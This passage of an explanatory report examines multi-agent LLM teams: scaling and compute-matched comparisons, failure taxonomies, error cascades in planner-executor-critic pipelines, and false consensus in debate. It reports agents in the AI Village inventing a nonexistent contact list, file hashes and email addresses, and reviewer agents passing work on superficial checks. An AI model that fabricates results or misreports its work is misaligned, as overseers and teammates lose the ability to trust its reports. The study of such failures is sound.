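The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the second number fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks. After accounting for this, Kim and colleagues downgrade the term used to calculate the threshold from a confirmed effect to a "directional pattern".

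A direct check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench provides better support. The rule held for fifteen of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark (94%), though each combination was tested on only twenty tasks and each success rate had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The average results include exceptions on both sides of the 45% threshold. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did much worse on command-line work, where single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time.

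### What coordination costs

A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and responds. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns to the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is 1.724, doubling the team multiplies the turns by about 3.3 (2 to the power 1.724), whereas an exponent of 1 would roughly double them. The 0.5 makes the increase slightly smaller for small teams, so going from three agents to six raises the total from about 24 turns to 69. On a fixed token budget, more turns leave fewer tokens for each, and the study concludes that each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents.

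That limit is a rough one, because the curve fits averages across arrangements, and the number of turns depends heavily on the arrangement. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns on average, while three that debated took 26.1. In a separate experiment with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Extra turns don't guarantee better results. Hybrid teams took 44.3 turns and centralised ones 27.7, with no significant difference in success.

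Kim and colleagues also report a penalty for tool use. They define efficiency as the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. By this measure, a single agent scores 0.466 and the teams score between 0.074 and 0.234. In the regression, the interaction between efficiency and the number of tools has a coefficient of −0.096. They interpret this as a sign that teams are at a greater disadvantage on tasks with many tools, because each agent has a smaller budget for learning and using them.

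The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there are only six tool counts, one per benchmark. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), while centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest (2). The coefficient's negative sign is also odd. A single agent is the most efficient arrangement, so the formula becomes less favourable to it as tools are added, which is the opposite of a penalty on teams.

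Error amplification is the most easily misunderstood measure. It uses the trace, the record of everything the agents did, to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set to 1. Independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. Independent teams probably scored highest because they lack an orchestrator's check.

Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks overall, against 53.4% for single agents. That is a ratio of about 1.2, so they did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. For centralised teams the ratio was almost exactly 1. In the regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The amplification figures are a reason to put a check between the workers and the final answer, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how often a team will be wrong.

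### What the formula can predict

Kim and colleagues tested the regression by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicting the success rates of the rest. They measured accuracy with R-squared, the share of the variation in success rates that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The regression scored 0.373. A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, scored 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little predictive accuracy.

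The same formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on the model's ability alone. The two results are compatible because a formula's predicted success rates can all be off by 15 points in the same direction and still rank the arrangements correctly.

An R-squared of 0.373 is too low for an insurer to forecast how often a planned team will succeed. The 87% figure can help with choosing an arrangement, but only for kinds of task that have already been tested, because the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Anyone planning a team for a new kind of task would still need to run a trial.

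### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team can look better than a single agent simply because it uses more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes counting a team's win only when the single-agent method used at least as much compute as the team. If a single-agent method matches the team with no more compute, the team gets no credit.

Debate shows how quickly the costs mount up. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before every new round, the debate costs as much as this many separate attempts by one agent:

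KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. Reading each other's messages adds as many tokens as 40r single attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 single attempts and was right on 56.7% of questions. A vote over sixteen separate attempts used fewer tokens and was right on 58.1%. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the debate showed no benefit from the extra tokens.

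Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, which included 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported the result of a vote over several attempts. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this share can't be taken as typical of the field.

Tran and Kiela made the cleanest comparison for teams with different roles. They limited the total number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and divided that total among a team's members. In one team, a planner, several workers and an aggregator worked in sequence. In another, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each worked on the whole question in parallel. The table shows average accuracy over two sets of multi-step questions and four models.

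| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning, so the first row is not very informative. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led every team by at least 3 points, and at 10,000 only the sequential team was clearly behind. The budgets were upper limits, and single agents usually used less of them than teams did. Among the exceptions, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro led the single agent by 3 to 5 points on the harder question set at every budget from 500 tokens up, although the gap narrowed when the single agent was prompted to consider several interpretations first.

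The two approaches also failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The team looked into more possibilities, which sometimes helped it find the answer but more often led it away from the question.

*MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for research on combining models, reports that most collaboration methods beat models working alone in 61.0% of settings on average, by up to 25.8%. Unless the compute budgets are equal, such a figure combines the benefit of collaboration with the benefit of more compute. In coding, by contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two models together doing worse than one.

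### Coordination as a separate layer

Unequal information can distort a comparison as much as unequal compute. If a team's planner sees more documents than the single agent, the team may do better because of the extra documents rather than the planning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) therefore divides a system into three layers. The information layer holds the data and tools, and the agent layer holds each agent's model and prompt. The coordination layer sits between them and covers roughly what Kim and colleagues call the communication structure and the orchestration policy. A developer can then change the coordination layer without changing the other two.

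One study compared five ways of arranging agents using Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than those in the equal-budget tests above. The agents estimated probabilities for 100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without web search. The researchers predicted in advance how each arrangement would affect calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. Three of the five predictions held, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study also didn't hold total compute equal, so it can't establish whether coordination is worth the compute it uses on a newer model.

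Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. For most tasks, tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best size.

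A second experiment did measure quality. Wu and colleagues built a team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, and compared it with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework with fixed roles, but it used four times as many tokens. In the comparison with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, the team completed 85.7% of functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Token use was nearly equal, but the team took about a third longer. A lead of 3.7 points on only five applications is weak evidence that the team performs better.

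### Choosing an arrangement

These results suggest a procedure for deciding whether a task needs a team:

1. Run one agent, with all the material, on past cases whose outcomes are known. Record its success rate and token use.
2. List the parts of the task and mark those that an agent could finish without waiting for another part's result.
3. If most parts have to wait, keep the single agent. If they don't, and the single agent succeeds on less than about half of the cases, try a team. An orchestrator is a sensible start when the parts have to form one answer, and direct exchange between agents may suit an open-ended search better.
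4. Give the single agent at least as many tokens as the team used, for longer reasoning or for several attempts and a vote. Keep the team only if it still wins.

The procedure covers accuracy and cost, but an organisation may also separate agents for security. The insurer, for example, does not let the agent that reads customers' documents make payments.

Suppose a restaurant files an insurance claim for income lost during a flood. One agent can study the accounts, another the flood records and a third the repair invoices, all at the same time. If a single agent gets 35% of such claims right, the insurer has good reason to try three workers under an orchestrator, because the task resembles the financial analysis on which teams did best. Suppose the team gets 50 of 100 test claims right. The team is probably worth using if a single agent with the same budget gets only 36. If the single agent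 gets 48, the difference could easily be chance, and the insurer should keep using the single agent because it is simpler.

Suppose a customer moves house, adds a driver to her car policy and cancels three months later, and the insurer has to calculate her refund. The move changes the base premium, the new driver's surcharge is applied to that premium, and the refund depends on the premium and the surcharge. An agent assigned to the cancellation would have to wait for the agents handling the move and the new driver. If a single agent gets 60% of these cases right, both the order of the steps and that success rate are reasons not to use a team. The insurer would do better to keep one agent and have ordinary software check its arithmetic.

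## How errors pass from one role to the next

Suppose the insurer has a team of agents handle refunds on cancelled car policies after all. A planner reads the customer's request and sets out what to calculate, an executor does the calculation, and a critic reviews the result before the insurer pays. One customer pays $730 a year, or $2 a day, for a policy that began on 1 January. She writes that she wants to "cancel from 3/4", meaning 3 April. The planner misreads the date and tells the executor, in ordinary sentences, that she cancelled on 4 March and should get back the premium for the rest of the year.

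The message no longer contains "3/4", so the executor cannot tell that the date was in doubt. It counts 303 remaining days and calculates a refund of $606. The critic reads the plan and the calculation, confirms that 303 times $2 is $606, and approves the refund, although the correct amount was $546.

Researchers call this a cascading error, a mistake that later steps accept and build on. The executor and the critic made no arithmetic errors, but the insurer still overpaid by $60. The planner could have asked the customer which date she meant. Otherwise, it could have quoted her in its message, or the critic could have read her request instead of relying on the plan.

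### Ten steps at 95%

If a task takes ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The 60% is only a rough guide, because agents' errors are correlated here too. An ambiguous request, for example, is hard for every agent that reads it. The pipeline would get 95% of cases right if all ten steps failed on the same 5%, but only 50% if no two steps ever failed on the same case. The calculation also leaves out that a wrong input can make a competent agent fail, and that a later agent can sometimes repair an earlier mistake. The insurer therefore can't work out how often the team will be right by testing each agent separately on clean inputs.

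How far an error spreads depends largely on how soon it is found. In software, automated tests can expose many errors quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that long-range planning is harder because there is no correct answer to compare a plan with, and an early error compounds over every later step.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts first studied 150 traces from five frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them, naming failures as they appeared instead of starting from a list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in batches of five and revised the definitions after each batch. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0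 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used to build the taxonomy.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The traces covered programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. The model found 77% of the failures that humans had labelled, and 83% of the labels it assigned matched the human labels (a kappa of 0.77). The shares below therefore depend mostly on o1's judgement.

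| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing recent conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Not asking about unclear information | 6.8% |
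| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding a fact that another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning one way and acting another | 13.2% |
| Verification (24%) | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 labelled. They don't give the proportion of runs in which a failure occurred, and one run can contain several.

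The shares also depend heavily on which frameworks the study included and how many runs came from each. ChatDev and MetaGPT both imitate a software company, but ChatDev's agents converse in pairs, while MetaGPT's pass documents from one role to the next. Cemri and colleagues ran both on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Agents failed to recognise the end of the task in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs, and stopped too early in 1 ChatDev run and 47 MetaGPT runs.

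The study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Qwen model and the small CodeLlama-7B. All are old by now, and the newest dates from early 2025. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures, because a badly designed organisation can fail even with capable members. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B had more failures of nearly every kind than failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash, so the choice of model still matters a good deal. However, the percentages in that paper are almost identical to those of Cemri and colleagues. They are therefore very unlikely to be a new measurement, and the percentages for current models remain unknown.

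### Failures that involve roles

Agents seldom abandoned their assigned roles, but in one ChatDev case the agent playing the chief product officer ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewing agent to focus on unusual cases. The number of programming tasks completed successfully rose from 8 to 11 out of 32 (25.0% to 34.4%), an increase too small to be strong evidence that clearer role descriptions help.

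More often, agents kept to their roles but failed to pass on information. In another recorded run, a supervisor agent had to log in to a phone service through a specialist agent. The specialist had the rule for formatting the username but didn't mention it, and the supervisor never asked. The logins kept failing, and the team didn't complete the task. It is hard to tell from the outside whether one agent withheld a missing fact, another ignored it or the software cut it from the history, so the small shares for these failure modes are probably less reliable than the group totals.

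Several of the largest categories of failure have little to do with roles. Repeating steps, acting against one's own reasoning and not recognising when to stop make up 41% of the failures, and a single agent can do all of these. Cemri and colleagues didn't label any single-agent runs for comparison, so MAST can't be used to establish how many more failures occur when work is divided into roles.

An agent can resolve an unclear handoff by asking. One question to the customer would have settled her cancellation date before anyone calculated anything. But telling agents to ask is not a reliable fix. ChatDev already encourages agents to seek details before they respond, and in the study's own team for everyday apps, built on the AppWorld benchmark, the specialists had instructions to consult their supervisor. Failures to ask still account for 6.8% of the total, and the study didn't test requests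 for clarification separately from other changes.

Under a stricter rule, ordinary software would halt the case while any required detail is marked as uncertain. This would catch a missing date, but it would catch "3/4" only if the planner identified the date as ambiguous, which it failed to do.

### Where pipeline errors start

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how errors moved between agents. Barrak sent 673 multiple-choice questions on logic, programming and school exam subjects through a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner proposed an answer, the executor answered after reading it, and the critic gave the final answer. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record at each stage whether an agent corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong. Eight line-ups combined GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5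 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper names both 3.5 and 4).

The planner's answer was wrong in 17% of runs. The rate varied from under 1% for Gemini on programming to 40% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, the set of exam questions. Barrak presents the repair and harm rates as totals for all three sets of questions, but they exactly match whole numbers of AGIEval runs and account exactly for the final errors on that set. If the rates cover only AGIEval, they give the following counts for its 2,104 runs.

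| Role | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled no more than about 1% of the correct ones, so they corrected far more errors than they introduced. The pipeline still ended with 60% as many errors as the planner had introduced, and at least 198 of the 228 final errors (87%) started with the planner.

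Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence over the result. This is partly a result of how errors are counted. The planner answers first, so a question too hard for all three agents counts as the planner's error. The comparison of models has a similar weakness. Claude made the most repairs as an executor, but it had more mistakes to repair than Gemini, because in one of its three line-ups it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and Gemini never did.

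Based on these rates, Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. This team correctly answered 92.4% of the exam questions, 99.2% of the programming questions and 83.8% of the logic questions. Gemini alone scored 92.4%, 99.2% and 84.5%, so an organisation with access to Gemini would have gained no accuracy from the two extra roles.

### What a structured handoff catches

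A structured handoff replaces free text with fixed fields. A schema specifies the fields a message must contain and the type of value each may hold, and software rejects any message that doesn't comply. In the refund example, the planner might have to supply the cancellation date, the daily premium, the customer's own words and a list of unresolved questions.

Barrak also compared two kinds of pipeline. In the simple version, each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer. In the version the paper calls accountable, software validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. Average accuracy was higher in the accountable version, by 17 points on programming, 4 on exam questions and about 2 on logic. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, came on the programming questions when Claude filled all three roles.

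Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly on its own but 96% as a planner, even though a planner receives only the question. Something other than the handoff must have changed, most likely the prompt or the way the software read the answers. The headline improvement of 36 points is therefore weak evidence for structured handoffs. The validated pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to 25 seconds per question.

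MetaGPT requires its agents to produce standard documents such as requirements and system designs. With GPT-4o, it had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in MAST's first two groups, system design and misalignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The two frameworks differ in other ways, so the documents may not explain all of the reduction. In HyperAgent, another of the seven frameworks, the planner divides each message into background and request, but the most common failures were still repeated steps and incorrect checks.

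Strict message formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), which re-implemented many multi-agent methods in one codebase, examined a method called AgentVerse running on the fairly small Qwen-2.5-14B. More than half of AgentVerse's failures on two tests, MMLU-Pro and MATH, were format errors, in which the team produced no final answer because a message had the wrong form. Stronger models should make fewer such errors, but a strict format still needs a fallback for when an agent can't follow it.

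Above all, a schema cannot catch a wrong value in the right format. "2026-03-04" is a valid date and falls within the policy period, so the refund would pass both tests. The field for the customer's own words would help more because it would show the critic the original "3/4", but only if the quotation is real. Software can check that the quoted words appear in the customer's message if it has access to that message.

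### The 93-person contact list

A made-up source can spread as far as a misread date. In the AI Village, a project run by the organisation AI Digest, several agents work towards open-ended goals. Each has its own computer and memory, and access to a group chat. In May and June 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The team was then OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

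AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3 announced a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", so the false claim now had a file name attached to it. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and collected the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet added three venues it had written to, and o3 later added some local media outlets.

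The error persisted in the agents' memories. The agents had also come to believe that their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes an organiser's explanation that one agent had probably hallucinated this and all of them had then recorded it. The four matching memories looked like independent confirmations, but they had the same source.

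Long-running agents are especially prone to carrying errors forward because they work from summaries of their own earlier steps. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a magazine article that draws on the AI Village, describes how these summaries lose the evidence behind a claim. During a session, an agent can often check the claim against its log of actions. After enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given.

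A record of an artefact's provenance, or where it came from, addresses this more directly than a schema does. For the mailing list, the record would have shown that Sonnet created the file after a message from o3, that the file was empty, and that it had not been exported from another system. A memory entry could include the same information, so that "o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts" does not turn into "we have a list of 93 contacts".

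Ordinary software has to write the provenance records, because an agent's own account may also be invented. According to the timeline, a language model's summary that may contain errors, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is calculated from a file's contents, so it can't be calculated for a missing file. No trial has measured how much provenance records would have helped here. They show who introduced a claim, but agents still have to treat a teammate's unsupported claim as unsupported.

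The case is a single anecdote with models from early 2025, but newer models in the same project also made things up. In a later season, four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The emails don't show whether newer models would accept each other's inventions as readily as the earlier team did.

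### Recovering from a mistake

Most teams that succeed still make mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They sorted the failures into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models did most of the sorting. To test coverage, people described the errors in 200 of the debates without seeing the categories, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the detailed labels.

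The study then compared the failed debates with 500 that reached the right answer. The labelling model didn't know which were which.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. The failed teams differed mainly in not correcting their errors. Persistent wrong framing, which means holding on to a misreading of the question despite a correction, was over seven times as common in failed debates. Part of the gap was bound to appear, because a team that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

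Pitre and colleagues also found that after an agent made an unsupported assumption, the team went on to ignore a tool's result in 11.4% of cases, about one and a half times the rate in comparable debates without the assumption. This is consistent with a cascade, but the order of the errors doesn't prove that one caused the other. Agents in a debate are also under pressure to agree, which is a different mechanism from a bad handoff.

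These percentages can't be compared with MAST's, because they are shares of debates, while MAST's are shares of failures. Pitre and colleagues also leave out software teams and agents that work for long periods through shared files, so their categories haven't been tested on anything like the contact list. MAST covers software teams, but with older models. Pitre and colleagues' more recent study used only open models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-120B, so it doesn't show how the most capable commercial models behave either.

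In the study's comparison of team designs, giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. A tool for retrieving evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several linked facts.

### Checking against the original task

Many checking agents test something easier than whether the task was done correctly. Cemri and colleagues found reviewers that confirmed only that a program compiled, or that no notes about unfinished work remained in the code, even when their prompts asked for a thorough review. One ChatDev team produced a chess program that passed such checks without being tested against the rules of chess. Similarly, in one case from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment with prediction markets, the later agents in a forecasting sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence passed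 to them had any substance.

Cemri and colleagues tested whether better checks help by changing ChatDev so that work went back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review. They describe this as adding a check against the high-level objective. ChatDev's success on the 32 programming tasks rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, a standard programming test that ChatDev already did well on, the score rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The change combined a different check with extra rounds of revision, so the study can't separate their effects.

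In a second trial, two agents built with the AG2 framework attempted 200 school-level maths problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. A new team with a separate verifier reached only 85.5%, a gain that could be chance. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89%. Asking the existing agents to check their work was at least as effective as adding a verifier.

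To check the refund plan against the original task, the critic reads the customer's request and works out the cancellation date itself, preferably before it sees the plan, and then compares its date with the planner's. A critic on the same model may repeat the misreading, so software should also flag any date that has two valid readings. If the customer had written "23/4", the date would have had only one valid reading and needed no flag.

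### Returning to an earlier step

Once someone finds the mistake, the team has to undo the work that depended on it. Rollback means restoring the state saved before the error and running the later steps again. In the refund case, the software would correct the date, discard the executor's calculation and the critic's approval, and restart from the executor. To do this, it needs a saved copy of each handoff and a record of which results relied on which inputs. It also has to identify the step that introduced the error, which is hard in a long trace.

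Telling agents about an error doesn't always remove it. People in the AI Village corrected the team several times in the chat, but the agents kept searching for the list. A proper rollback would have removed the claim from every agent's memory and deleted the empty file and the lists rebuilt from it.

Direct evidence for rollback is scarce. Cemri and colleagues describe replayable logs of agents' actions as promising but did not test them. The closest thing they tried was the revision loop in ChatDev. Pitre and colleagues found that agents often corrected a simple misreading of the question, but a wrong framing that had survived an earlier correction usually lasted to the end of the debate. They suggest having agents reconsider the question independently instead of continuing the same discussion. That would favour restarting from the original request without the old messages, since an agent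 that rereads them also rereads the error.

A rollback can change only the insurer's own records. Once the payment agent has sent $606, the software can recalculate the refund, but someone has to ask the customer to return $60. The insurer should therefore compare the date with her original request before it releases the money, while a correction takes only a few more model calls.

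## How discussion produces agreement on wrong answers

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Developers hope that an agent will notice a mistake in its reasoning when it reads a better argument. But an agent with the right answer may give it up because the others disagree. The team then reaches a false consensus, in which the agents agree on a wrong answer and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

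### The debate procedure

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out the usual procedure for N agents and T rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent gets the question again, along with its own latest answer and those of the agents it is connected to, and writes a new answer. All agents do this at the same time.
3. The agents repeat step 2 until they have completed T rounds.
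4. Software counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

With T = 0, this is a plain majority vote. In some versions, a separate judge agent reads the discussion and picks the answer. In others, the debate ends as soon as all the agents agree.

Suppose the insurer gives a $300 claim for spoiled food to five assessors, who have only the claim form and the policy. The policy covers food that spoils when the public electricity supply fails. The customer writes that a circuit breaker in her house tripped. The policy therefore doesn't cover her loss.

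| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Agents D and E noticed the words "public supply", but D wasn't sure that they ruled out a tripped breaker. When D saw that the other three agents agreed on a different answer, it switched to theirs. E was then alone against four and switched too.

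A vote before the discussion would also have returned "covered", but by 3–2, and that split would have given the insurer a reason to send the claim to the claims officer. The discussion removed this warning by turning the vote into 5–0, which looks like five confirmations. Because the claim is under $500, the payment agent pays it.

### Why debate adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why debate may not help. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, each agent adds one to the matching count for each response it has just read, including its own.

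If five such agents happen to split 2–3 against the right answer, each ends up with counts of 5 and 5, and its chance of being right falls to 50%. If they split 4–1 in favour, the counts become 7 and 3, and the chance rises to 70%. On average, three of the five are right, which gives 6 and 4, or 60% again. If pₜ is an agent's chance of giving the right answer at round t, then:

E[pₜ | beliefs at round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

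Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where any bet can win or lose but the expected total stays the same. Debate can likewise correct or mislead an agent on a particular question without making it more accurate overall.

Voting improves accuracy. If the five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they hold one round of debate first, the majority is right slightly less often, 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but because they have all read the same five answers, they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

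Choi and colleagues also prove that, with enough independent agents, the vote is almost certain to be right as long as each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. This holds even if each agent is wrong more often than right.

The martingale result assumes that an agent gives every answer the same weight, whatever the reasons behind it, and that the agents whose answers it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is. The first assumption fails when an agent can prove its answer. Suppose four agents say that 8,051 is a prime number, and a fifth says it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The others can check this by multiplying, so the one correct answer should outweigh the four wrong ones, and debate can do better than a vote. But if agents argue for a wrong answer more persuasively than for the right one, the wrong answer gets more weight and debate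 becomes harmful.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could improve if agents kept their answers once they were correct. After five rounds, a team's score on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method needs the answer key, so it only shows what might be possible. Two other versions don't need the key. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions scored higher than ordinary debate, but their averages of at most about 76% were slightly below the 76.9% for a vote with no debate.

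### Debate against voting in experiments

In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues ran teams of five identical agents on seven tests of arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The table gives average accuracy for two small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
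| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads only some, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Central agent rewrites the answer, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting scored higher than every form of debate, and longer debates mostly scored lower than shorter ones. For Qwen, much of the gap came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the team scored 67% after five rounds of debate, below a single agent's 81.4%. Without the arithmetic test, voting had no lead over a two-round debate, averaging 73.2% against 73.4%.

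Voting's lead over debate on school maths almost disappeared with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% with a vote and 93.7% after five rounds of debate. Debate was slightly better than voting on medical questions when the agents had different personas (84.2% against 82.4%), but the same kind of team did much worse on school maths (80.3% against 93.7%).

To show that discussion itself helps, a debate must also outperform agents that revise alone, because a second attempt can help even without others' comments. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents through three rounds on two hard tests. Agents that corrected their own work in isolation did better than agents in unguided debate. These models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

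Debates that begin with disagreement often end in agreement on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%). The majority may have been wrong from the start on many of these, as in the insurance example, so a vote at the start would not have given the right answer to all of them. On engineering questions, stopping each debate once everyone agreed gave the wrong answer 17.4% of the time.

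Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in about 60% of the failed debates they studied (1,913 of 3,211). In about a third of the failed debates, agents agreed because others agreed, and nobody checked the answer. Both shares cover only failed debates, so they don't show how likely a new debate is to fail in these ways.

In the forecasting experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, was asked whether the price of US crude oil would fall to $100 in April. Three arrangements without debate gave probabilities between 55% and 85%, while two with several rounds of discussion gave 12% and 15%. The price did fall to $100. This was one of the three questions, out of 100, on which the arrangements disagreed most, and they didn't differ significantly across the full set. The case therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

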